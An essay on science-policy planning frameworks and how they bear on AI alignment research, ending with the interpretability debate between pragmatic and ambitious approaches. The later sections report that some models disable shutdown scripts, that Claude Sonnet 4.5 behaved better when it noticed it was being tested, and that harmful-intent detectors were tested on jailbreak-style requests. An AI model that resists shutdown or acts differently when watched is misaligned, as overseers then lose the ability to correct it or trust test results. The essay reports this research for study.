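# Research planning frameworks from science policy and their use in AI alignment

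## What choice do these planning frameworks help researchers make?

A research planning framework is a method for deciding which research to do next. Governments, funding agencies and industries developed several during the twentieth century, mostly because they had more proposals than money and had to justify their choices. Research can start from a result that somebody wants, or from a question that somebody finds interesting or thinks they can answer, with any uses turning up later. The frameworks are different ways of dividing effort between these two kinds of research. AI safety researchers now face the same choice, and a few have begun to borrow the older methods.

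### Alignment and its two starting points

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. Engineers build a language model by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, until its outputs score well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and the finished network can still behave in ways nobody asked for, which makes alignment hard. Most machine-learning research is meant to raise a model's average performance, but alignment researchers tend to care more about its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may appear mainly where nobody is checking. Many also work on interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour, often by studying its internal workings.

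Goal-directed planning, which alignment researchers call backchaining, starts from a desired result or a feared failure and works backward to the research needed. Suppose a team fears that a future model will pass every safety test and then misbehave once people rely on it. To catch such a model, someone would need a way to find hidden aims inside a network. To know whether the method works, they would need a network whose hidden aim they already know. So the first project is to train a small model with a planted bad habit and give it to a second team that has to find the habit.

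A different researcher notices that some units inside an image-recognition network respond to curves, and she sets out to map them because the problem is interesting and looks solvable. Years later, someone may use her maps to check a model for deception or to build a faster model, or nobody may use them. This is exploratory research, which people in the field also call forward-chaining.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to encourage curiosity-driven exploration or work aimed directly at safety. Defenders of exploration cite Darwin, who studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. On this view, an interpretability team should prefer a recruit who finds neural networks fascinating to one who worries about AI but finds networks dull. Critics reply that people get more out of a technique when they keep asking whether it would help with safety, and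 that a good deal of admired interpretability work has done little for alignment so far. They admit, however, that the useful work builds on curiosity-driven research. Exploration in this field can also do harm, a complication mostly absent from older science policy debates, because a better understanding of neural networks can make AI systems more capable as well as safer.

### Bush's case for undirected research

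The argument for letting scientists follow their curiosity is much older than AI alignment. Its best-known version is *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the President by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run the US government's wartime research office. Bush argued that basic research "creates the fund of new knowledge" from which all practical applications must come. Much American technology rested on discoveries Europeans had made in the nineteenth century, and he warned that a country that depended on others for basic research would be "slow in its industrial progress" (passage reprinted in Tufts Now, 2025). He therefore proposed a national science foundation to pay for basic research and scientific education.

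Bush described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes identifies two claims that grew out of this description, and both are reasons for the foundation not to fund only useful research. The first is that the search for understanding conflicts with the search for use. Bush thought that if an institution mixed them, the applied work would drive out the pure. The second is that basic research sets the pace of technological improvement. Stokes adds that later readers made the first claim stronger by treating the line about practical ends as a definition, whereas Bush defined basic research by its attempt to find more general natural laws.

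Together, the two claims form the linear model of innovation. Basic research produces general knowledge, applied research turns that knowledge toward a use, and development turns the use into a product, with knowledge flowing only in that direction. A planner who believes this should fund good scientists at the first stage, let them choose their topics, and save the planning for later stages. Bush's emphasis "set the tone" for American federal support of science for several decades, according to the ERC Association's *ERC Program Origins*, a history of the engineering research centres that the National Science Foundation (NSF) later set up.

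Economists added another argument for public funding, which is that firms will pay too little for knowledge their competitors can use for free. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of research on how grants work, Azoulay and Li (2022) consider this argument still sound, even though economists have since found that firms do some basic research and have questioned the line between pure and applied work. The argument supports government funding but does not settle whether the funded researchers should have a goal in mind.

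### Project Hindsight and TRACES

If the linear model is right, researchers who trace finished technologies back to their source should find undirected research there. The US Defense Department ran a version of this test in the 1960s, though its aim was to learn whether the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since World War II had paid off.

Project Hindsight studied 20 recent weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a transport aircraft, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers compared each with the older system that had done the same job, looked for science or technology the older one lacked, and traced each novelty back to the people who first had the idea. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The final report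 (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 710 events, most of them from 1946 to 1963.

The results counted against Bush's view. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, the 1967 *Science* article that made the study famous, classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 percent, or about two events. According to the final report, the people doing the work were aiming at a specific system requirement in 61 percent of the events, and over 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on the application had defined the problem. Industry and other agencies had paid for about 40 percent of research in the relevant fields, yet 95 percent of the knowledge used in the weapons came from work that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly.

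The NSF, which funded the kind of research that had just scored 0.3 percent, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. It follows events back as far as the 1850s. The ferrite history, for instance, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. The study sorts events into three classes: "non-mission" research done for the sake of knowledge, "mission-oriented" research done for a particular application, and development. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, which peaked between twenty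 and thirty years before the innovation.

So one study found almost no undirected science behind new technology and the other found that most of it was undirected. The time window explains a good part of the gap. In the Defense Department's own data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected work took twenty years or more. A study that looks back eighteen years or so will miss a lot of the slower kind. The TRACES figures give a sense of how much. Twenty years before each innovation, 70 percent of the non-mission events had already happened, against 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. Ignore everything older than twenty years and the non-mission share drops from about 70 percent to somewhere between 40 and 55 percent. (This is a rough calculation, which assumes that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research.)

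That is a large drop, but it gets nowhere near 0.3 percent, so the window cannot be the whole story. Other choices pushed the same way:

- The Defense Department's teams counted only what was new since the previous system, which was typically 10 to 20 years older. Anything that both generations relied on, such as Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, cancelled out.
- The two studies drew the line around "undirected" differently. The Defense Department's category was narrow: mostly small projects by one or two investigators, which they had started themselves and which belonged to no larger programme of a mission agency. Each TRACES team classified its own events and had a looser definition to work with.
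- TRACES stopped counting when a product first appeared, which leaves out the engineering that improves it afterwards. The Defense Department's teams kept counting through development, and for the Minuteman II missile about 60 percent of the events came after engineering development had begun.

Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Project Hindsight, was more careful about its findings than many people who quoted him. He wrote that the project could not support conclusions about the long-term value of undirected basic research, because many of the important events fell outside the period it covered. He doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics and only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor. When basic science did contribute to a weapon, its value was comparatively great, but a count that weights every event equally cannot show this.

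The study is still decent evidence that weapons improve over a decade or two through many modest advances, most of them made by people who knew what problem they were solving. As a check, two teams separately traced the same torpedo. The team with the larger sample found about 90 percent of the other team's events, and the breakdown by funder and type of laboratory was essentially the same. TRACES is decent evidence that some major inventions rest on old research done without those inventions in mind. Both findings can be true, and neither is enough to decide how a funder should split next year's budget.

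### Why this kind of evidence is hard to read

A different time window would not fix the larger problem of survivorship bias, because both studies started with things that worked. If a funder backs 1,000 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, and ten of each end up in a product, anyone tracing the products back will find an even split and may conclude that the two approaches do equally well. But one in ten directed projects succeeded, compared with one in a hundred undirected projects. If the numbers of projects were swapped, the undirected projects would have the higher success rate, and the products would still be evenly split. Counting successes is therefore very little help in choosing an approach without also counting the projects the funder started.

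The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that its teams had examined only successes and had no control group, partly because failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but was a source of much useful technology. Isenson said he could not promise success to people who copied the management style he found behind the successes. But he then assumed that other styles must have failed somewhat more often because they appeared less often in his sample, which does not follow unless one knows how often people tried them.

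He also reported that in at least four cases, an idea that later became a dominant technology was first rejected, and its backers had to look for money elsewhere. This finding is in tension with the usual use of his study as an argument for tight direction. He thought a reasonable cost-effectiveness test would probably have killed those technologies, and he recommended that every field keep several independent sources of funding.

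The case for curiosity-driven research also relies on selected success stories, and these are better known. Azoulay and Li give two examples. Gleevec, a remarkably effective leukaemia drug, grew out of decades of publicly funded work on the genetics of cancer, much of it done before anyone had thought of the treatment. In the 1970s, the NSF gave a young professor named Ronald Rivest a grant for "concrete computational complexity", which he used to help invent RSA, the encryption method that helped make secure internet commerce possible. No planner would have written either result into a proposal. But the same agencies also funded many lesser-known projects that failed or produced only small gains.

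One remedy is to start from the grants instead of the products. Azoulay and Li report that over 40 percent of grants from the US National Institutes of Health lead to research that a private company's patent later cites, a percentage that at least takes into account the grants that did not. It is better still to compare scientists who received money with similar scientists who did not, and Azoulay and Li suggest that funders go further and run randomised experiments on their own practices. However, little of the work they review bears directly on the choice here, because comparing funded with unfunded people doesn't show whether money does more good when it comes with a goal attached.

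### Six ways of handling the choice

Azoulay and Li's rule is that a funder can direct research only if it can specify in advance the result it wants. In 2006 Netflix could offer $1 million for a better film-recommendation algorithm because it could measure improvement with a single number, and more than 2,000 teams entered. Nobody could have designed a similar contest to find the bacterium that biologists discovered in a Yellowstone hot spring, which became the basis of a standard method for copying DNA some two decades later. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field is more like the Netflix contest or the Yellowstone discovery, and the frameworks in the following sections differ in how much a planner must know at the start.

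- Use-inspired basic research is the search for fundamental understanding on questions that scientists choose with a practical use in mind, a combination to which Stokes gave its own quadrant in a chart of research types.
- The Heilmeier questions are a short list that DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, asks of every proposed research programme.
- Under the ARPA model, which copies DARPA's way of working, temporary programme managers design programmes, choose the projects and actively manage them.
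- In mission-oriented research, a government states a public goal, such as landing people on the Moon, and organises and funds research to reach it.
- Backcasting means describing a desired future and then working backward to the steps that would lead there.
- A technology roadmap is a shared, dated list of the performance levels that a field needs and the problems in the way.

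## What is use-inspired basic research, and does the evidence support it?

Stokes (1997) argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* that use-inspired basic research, which seeks understanding with a use in mind, deserves its own category because Bush's followers had treated understanding and use as rival aims. If Stokes is right, a funder does not always have to give up one to get the other. His historical argument is strong, but the best quantitative evidence comes from American medical research and addresses a slightly different question.

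### Two questions instead of one scale

People usually place research on a scale that runs from basic to applied. Stokes asked where Louis Pasteur, the French chemist who helped found microbiology, would go on it. Pasteur cared a great deal about both understanding and practical use, so he belongs at both ends of the scale at once, not in the middle. Stokes therefore replaced the scale with two axes, one for how far the pursuit of fundamental understanding drives the work and one for how far practical use does. Treating each axis as a yes-or-no question gives a table with four cells.

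| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Stokes gave this cell no name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr wanted a working model of the atom but had no immediate use for it. Thomas Edison wanted to sell electric light, and according to Stokes he never gave his staff five minutes to consider the deeper significance of their findings. When Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, he saw the effect now named after him, recorded it in his notebook and moved on. If he had tried to explain it, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

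Stokes insisted that the unnamed cell was not empty. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) reprints the passage in which he explained that it holds careful study of particular things by people who want neither a general theory nor a product. His example was the research on the markings of birds that went into Peterson's field guide. The old scale had no place for research that aimed at neither use nor understanding, because less of one meant more of the other. Stokes therefore thought the table did more than rearrange the old scale.

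Stokes gives a political explanation for why the scale lasted so long despite a counterexample as obvious as Pasteur. After the war, American scientists wanted continued federal money with less federal control of their work. Bush wanted his foundation to award most federal research grants, insulated from politics. Instead the government gave nuclear science to the Atomic Energy Commission, military science to the Defense Department and medical research to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the NSF finally opened in 1950, it was left mostly with pure research in universities, so the idea that pure research is the source of all technology suited it well. Stokes thought that the broad foundation Bush wanted could not have held on to that idea for long, because it would have had to meet the government's practical needs.

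### Pasteur's work on fermentation

As a young man, Pasteur studied crystals, seemingly out of curiosity. His work fit the quadrant that Stokes named after him only later, when he took up practical problems. His work on fermentation, which The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant* describes briefly, shows how a practical problem can lead to basic science.

Pasteur's work on fermentation began as an industrial job, improving how French producers made wine, beer and vinegar. He asked what fermentation was, rather than trying one recipe after another until something worked as Edison did later, and showed that microbes cause it. This general fact about nature also changed the producers' problem, because a spoiled batch may be one that the wrong microbes got into. He also discovered that some organisms can live without oxygen, a breakthrough in microbiology that was not part of the job. The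 same line of work led him to disprove the theory that life can arise spontaneously from lifeless matter, according to the physical scientist Jeff Tsao in *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*. The work also had a practical result, and gently heating a drink to kill the microbes in it is still called pasteurisation.

The practical use determined Pasteur's topic but not his findings. A planner who had asked him for better vinegar and funded only experiments on vinegar recipes would have got neither the microbiology nor, probably, the best cure for spoiled wine.

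Pasteur's work on vaccines went in the other direction. A botched experiment in his research on livestock diseases gave him the clue to the first engineered vaccine. The Roots of Progress uses this contrast to argue that Stokes misdescribed Pasteur. On this account, a project at any given moment aims at either a discovery or an invention, and Pasteur was unusually good at switching between them. The inventors of the transistor similarly set out to build a device, turned from engineering to physics several times when they got stuck, and then returned to engineering.

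Stokes can accept most of this, because his axes describe a whole body of work rather than what a scientist was doing at a given moment. But it matters to a manager whether people like Pasteur hold both aims at once or alternate between them. If they hold both at once, it may be enough to hire them and give them a practical problem. If they alternate, they also need permission to change direction halfway through, which means broad goals, loose deadlines and reviewers who do not penalise an engineer for spending a year on theory.

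### How understanding and technology feed each other

The psychologist Klahr thinks Stokes's readers have focused on the wrong diagram. Fifteen pages after the famous table, the book has a second diagram, which Stokes called a revised dynamic model. Existing understanding sits at the bottom left and existing technology at the bottom right, with improved versions of each at the top. Pure basic research runs up the left side and pure applied research up the right. Use-inspired basic research sits in the middle, where it can draw on either side and contribute to either.

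Stokes described scientific understanding and technology as "loosely coupled trajectories". Scientists often improve their understanding with little help from technology, and engineers often improve products by tinkering, without new science. At other times one changes the other a great deal, and this can happen without use-inspired basic research as an intermediate step. Klahr's examples are solid-state physics, which ended up in mobile phones, and the problems of running electrical power networks, which led to abstract mathematics about networks in general.

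The physical chemist Irving Langmuir, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on surfaces, is the clearest case of technology coming first. He became fascinated by the surfaces inside electronic components made by General Electric. No scientist had seen such surfaces before, because they did not exist in any form that people could study until engineers built them. He worked out their physics, and in doing so laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market position for years. The linear model has no place for this, since the thing that needed explaining was itself a product. (Anyone who studies a trained neural network is in much the same position.)

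### What became of 365,000 medical grants

All of this evidence comes from individual cases, nearly all of them successes. Li et al. (2017) avoided this survivorship problem by starting with 365,380 NIH grants, almost all of those awarded between 1980 and 2007, and checking which ones later patents drew on. About 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one belonging to a university or hospital, and 31 percent led to an article cited in a private company's patent. Under 1 percent led directly to a patent on a drug that US regulators approved, and 5 percent led to an article cited in such a patent.

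They then compared how often company patents cited the results of basic and applied grants. They point out that nobody agrees on what "basic" means, so they sorted the grants in four rough ways.

| How Li et al. sorted the grants | Share of sample | Links to company patents |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract concerns a disease | 50% | 35% of these grants, against 30% of the rest |
| The abstract concerns humans | 49% | Virtually identical to the rest |
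| The NIH had asked for proposals on the topic | 24% | Similar to the rest, with slightly more links to approved drugs |
| How complex an organism the scientists studied | Only grants with no disease in the abstract | Simple organisms almost level with complex ones |

These gaps are too small to show that pure research leads or that it is dispensable. Timing differed a little more. Research without human subjects or patients kept adding links to approved drugs after links from patient-oriented research had levelled off, which fits the long delays that TRACES found.

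Li et al. did not test Stokes's idea, so this result does not show that he was right. The disease-oriented half of their grants includes both studies of how tumour cells send signals, which belong in Pasteur's quadrant, and trials of existing treatments, which belong in Edison's. Nobody has separated the two in these data, so it is not known whether grants that seek both understanding and use do better than grants that seek only one. Every grant also came from a health agency, so even the most basic research had a funder with a use in mind.

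The outcome measure has problems too. Companies cite articles partly for legal reasons, and they may cite more than they used. But the count misses scientists whom the NIH trained and companies later hired, and articles that influenced a patent only through another article.

### Money for one disease, patents for another

A link between a grant and a patent does not prove that the grant caused the patent, because the NIH may put money into areas that are about to advance quickly anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses a quirk in NIH rules to get around this problem.

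Committees of specialists in a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, score the applications. Institutes responsible for a disease area, such as cancer, then fund them in order of their rank within each committee until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, the outcome is close to luck. In one example, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications near the cut-off, each for $2 million, with the same average scores. Each field should expect about $5 million, but by chance cell signalling gets $4 million and tumour physiology gets $6 million. Azoulay and colleagues used these chance differences as a natural experiment, comparing how many patents private firms later filed in areas that received more or less than expected.

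An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced about 2.7 additional private-sector patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The count includes patents in the area that cite no NIH work, so it accounts for the possibility that public money merely replaced private money. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a plausible range from about zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison of research areas over time gave 3.2, with a much narrower range.

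Half of the resulting patents were for a different disease from the one the money was meant for. This figure is rough, because each patent is classified by the institute that funded the largest share of the NIH research it cites, and a few institutes don't focus on a particular disease. Still, anyone who judged a cancer programme only by its cancer patents would miss about half of the patents that resulted from it.

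Bush's supporters can take this as proof that nobody can aim basic research, while Stokes's supporters can reply that it is to be expected from work that seeks general understanding, whatever prompted it. The windfalls changed the amount of money but not its aim, so they can't show which side is right.

### Inventions that stay close to science

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones counted the citation steps from a patent back to the nearest scientific paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They found that patents closer to science tend to be more valuable.

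Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents close to science are more novel and more likely to be worth either a great deal or very little. This was not obvious in advance. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) points out that competitors could be expected to erode any advantage from using science, because they can read the same papers, and that many people in the technology industry think valuable inventions come from engineers and users.

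This evidence supports Stokes's view that the two trajectories touch, and it suggests that inventions made where they touch are often valuable. It is weak evidence for use-inspired research in particular, because a firm can build a valuable product on a paper whose author never thought about products, and the patent would still be one step from science. Value here also means what a patent is worth to its owner, and a funder who cares about the public may rank the same inventions quite differently.

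### Weak points in the quadrants

Stokes's table sorts research by motive, which is hard to observe, even in Pasteur's case. Stokes says that the mature Pasteur never did a study that was not applied. The Roots of Progress treats his research on livestock diseases as purely scientific. Tsao says that in the wine work, existing technology prompted questions that Pasteur then pursued out of curiosity. Tsao also gives Stokes's empty-looking cell the name "Fermi's quadrant" and puts there work that turns existing knowledge into something people want, such as the atom bomb. That cannot be right on Stokes's definitions, because the people who built the bomb had a use in mind. These three accounts classify one of the best-known careers in science differently. A grant officer has much less to go on, only a proposal by somebody who wants the money and can guess which motive the officer would like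 to see.

The best reply is that a funder can judge the project without knowing the scientist's private motives, by asking what general thing we would learn if it worked and who needs the answer. Stokes borrowed a phrase from the historian Gerald Holton for projects that have good answers to both questions, saying they deal with "basic scientific ignorance that lies at the heart of a social problem". Reviewers will still disagree about whether a proposal fits that description, and applicants will learn to write for it, but the evidence will be in the proposal.

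Stokes's examples are another weakness, because he placed people in cells after their work had made them famous. Besides Pasteur, he cites Lord Kelvin, John Maynard Keynes, and the chemists whose work underlay the dye industry. He does not mention chemists who looked for deep principles behind an industrial problem and found neither a principle nor a fix. This hardly matters for his dispute with Bush, since a few clear counterexamples can refute the claim that applied work always drives out pure. But they do not show that a funder who backs research combining the two will usually do well.

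Stokes also didn't offer a rule for dividing a budget between the cells, and Klahr says Stokes never meant to. Many writers have added arrows to the table that point towards Pasteur's corner, as though all research should end up there, but Stokes drew none. Klahr quotes two management scholars, Tushman and O'Reilly, who said that people who want only understanding or only use probably don't belong in a professional school. He thinks this gets Stokes badly wrong, and that a healthy field needs work of all four kinds.

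Klahr is right about the arrows, but he makes Stokes sound more neutral than he was. In his own essay, Stokes wrote that a realistic account of science would "very much accent the importance" of work in Pasteur's quadrant. He wanted governments to notice and fund that work, even though he did not rank it above the rest. That is a reasonable position, but it doesn't settle how much they should spend. The NIH figures don't help much either, because they are averages. Even if basic and applied grants do about equally well on average, the next million dollars could do far more good in one than in the other.

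### How much can a funder see in advance?

The comparison in Li et al.'s table closest to a planner's choice is between topics the NIH requested and topics scientists proposed. The requested topics did about as well, with slightly more approved drugs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to steer research, and it counts against the view that asking for something specific ruins the science. But the NIH chose where to make its requests, presumably where it expected them to work, so the result is weak evidence about steering in areas where nobody knows what to request.

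Azoulay and colleagues also have some direct evidence on whether reviewers can predict which grants will do better. Among 8,704 funded grants ranked within 25 places of the cut-off, they found no reliable relationship between a grant's rank and its publications, patents or links to drugs. Other economists have found that scores do predict results across the full range of funded grants. Reviewers therefore seem able to tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not a fairly good one from another ranked close to it.

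A grant's field seems to matter much more than whether it is labelled basic or applied. About fifteen years after funding, over 60 percent of grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases had led to research that a patent cites, compared with about 20 percent of grants from the institute for mental health. The gap between disease-oriented grants and the others was five points. Azoulay and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the institutes, because some diseases are harder to treat and the institutes fund different types of research. Still, funders who debate whether a proposal is basic or applied may be focusing on the less important question.

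Azoulay and Li conclude that when the promise of a line of research is hard to predict and can change over time, money spent on people and equipment may hold its value better than money spent on a particular project. This is because a trained scientist with a good laboratory can move to a better question when one turns up.

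## How would use-inspired basic research work in alignment?

Interpretability researchers have been arguing over a version of Stokes's question. Some want to choose projects by how much they help with safety tasks on current models. Others want a full account of how neural networks work, even if it takes much longer. Both sides published their cases within a few days of each other in December 2025. The dispute stems in large part from the field's experience with sparse autoencoders, a technique that took up much of its effort before a far simpler tool outperformed it.

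### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. The raw lists are hard to interpret because one number may play a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts such a list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Researchers hope each entry in the longer list will stand for a concept that a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms.

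Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder's entries against. Researchers therefore mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild the activations from a few non-zero entries, as a proxy for whether the entries matched those concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether autoencoders helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about.

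The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, using the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The team compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations chosen to best separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. They expected the probe to do better on familiar kinds of request. But they thought an autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector built from a few nameable concepts is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

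They trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some test requests were harmful and used new tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals. The score was the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder entry could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Extra training on chat data closed about half the gap.

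The autoencoder also seems to discard information needed for the task. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals scored less than 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests.

Autoencoders did help in one way. One of their entries that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly favours the probe.

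Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and two models. They made the tasks harder by cutting the training data, unbalancing the classes, adding wrong labels, or testing on data unlike the training set. They mostly tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average gain under any of these conditions, and they often did worse on data unlike the training set. Simple methods could also uncover faults in datasets much as autoencoders had. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind did the first study, also worked on this one, so the two are not fully independent.

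*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) later tested detectors on new combinations of known concepts. For example, a detector might be trained on inputs that pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, then tested on inputs that pair 1 with 3. If a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, two different combinations can produce the same activations, and no weighted sum can then separate them without error. Linear probes and autoencoders both failed in this setting. Sparse coding, an older method that computes a new description of each input instead of using a trained encoder, recovered the concepts.

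*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the more basic worry that probes, autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, where there is nothing to explain. It proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network to see how much of the finding remains.

There is fairly good evidence that researchers who can already name a concept and label examples of it should start with a probe. The evidence is much weaker on finding things nobody knew to look for, which may be what autoencoders do best. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool but stopped prioritizing basic research on them, and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

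### The pragmatic case

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. Looking back, it thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether the technique worked, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. A few tests on real tasks taught it far more. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now picks problems that it thinks people must solve for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to go well.

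A project starts with a target, which the team calls a North Star, and a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown misaligned behaviour falling to 0 percent. This result meant little because the model had become good at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with noticing a test and subtracted it, a technique known as steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent.

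The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. The direction it subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and using autoencoders worked no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this direction might contain something that causes bad behaviour, though it thinks that's unlikely.

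On this view, a good proxy task is one where success would be evidence of progress toward the target. Reconstructing activations more accurately does not meet this standard. Even a good task can become misleading if researchers optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write openly about their plans to lie would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that lies strategically.

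The team also wants researchers to try the simplest method first. Some models, when told that they will be shut down before they finish a set of maths problems, disable the shutdown script. Nanda's team asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did this out of something like self-preservation. Methods that look inside such a large model are resource-intensive, so the team read the model's written reasoning and then changed the prompt. Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and the team stopped there.

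Researchers can still follow their curiosity in a promising setting, but the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. They then look for a task that would confirm what they found, and drop the project if they cannot find one. The task can be as simple as testing a prediction about how the model's behavior will change if they alter part of the network.

One reader of the essay objected that the most important breakthroughs almost never have an identifiable use in advance. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. The team partly agrees. They think undirected work may well produce more of the biggest discoveries and that some of the field should do it, though they disagree among themselves about how much priority to give it. They argue only that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven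 work already attracts more people than its value justifies. But they find it hard to tell whether the most ambitious work is really overcrowded.

### The ambitious case

In a personal essay, *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He has safety in mind, and one of his reasons is that outward behaviour may not distinguish a scheming model from one that isn't scheming. Programmers who debug by printing a few values at a time get a sketchy and often misleading picture, whereas a debugger shows the program's state as it runs and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao hopes interpretability can do the same for neural networks.

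His other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Someone who understands why a fix works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure its progress, but he thinks ambitious work already has them. Researchers can replace part of a network's activations with what their explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs. They can also switch off everything outside a circuit (the small set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour) and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers must start with weaker versions and tighten them over time.

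Gao also cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because his group finds its circuits in new models trained to be easier to interpret, not in ordinary ones, and that full understanding may be impossible.

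A commenter on Gao's essay pressed this last point, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Aiming only to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, would not avoid the problem. To be certain of one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which again takes knowledge of the whole. If the goal is only good but fallible arguments, the commenter found it unclear how it differs from the pragmatic goal. He still wanted ambitious work in the field's portfolio, and thought that he and Gao might not differ much on what people should do.

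Much of the remaining disagreement is about how well lessons from today's models will apply to later ones. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. The team also thinks that learning which methods work matters more than most facts about today's models, since those models are still far from the dangerous ones. Gao puts more weight on understanding why something works, because he expects that understanding to remain useful if the technology changes. The two sides also disagree about whether a measure internal to interpretability can show progress. The history of autoencoders supports the pragmatists here, since reconstruction error improved for years without showing much about usefulness. Gao's tests are more demanding than reconstruction error, but they could mislead in the same way.

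### Stokes applied to the dispute

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, treats the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as a repeat of the one between applied and basic science. It describes pragmatic work as incremental research with simple techniques, and ambitious work as riskier research that builds new tools and theory. It recommends that both groups move towards use-inspired basic research, and claims that each would innovate faster if it did. Ideally, this research would produce fixes that carry over to new situations, and show where those fixes should and should not work.

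The harmful-intent detector shows what use-inspired basic research might involve. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, but Smith and colleagues could not say why it beat the autoencoder. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, or the autoencoder may learn the right concepts badly, miss some of them, or represent misleading patterns as readily as real ones. The team guessed at a mixture of these and turned to other topics, which is sensible if the aim is a working detector. A use-inspired researcher would stay with the question, because the answer would help predict when the detector will fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives this kind of answer by identifying a condition under which linear probes must make mistakes. An ambitious researcher would have to make the opposite change, and explain a behaviour that worries a safety auditor instead of one that is easy to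 isolate.

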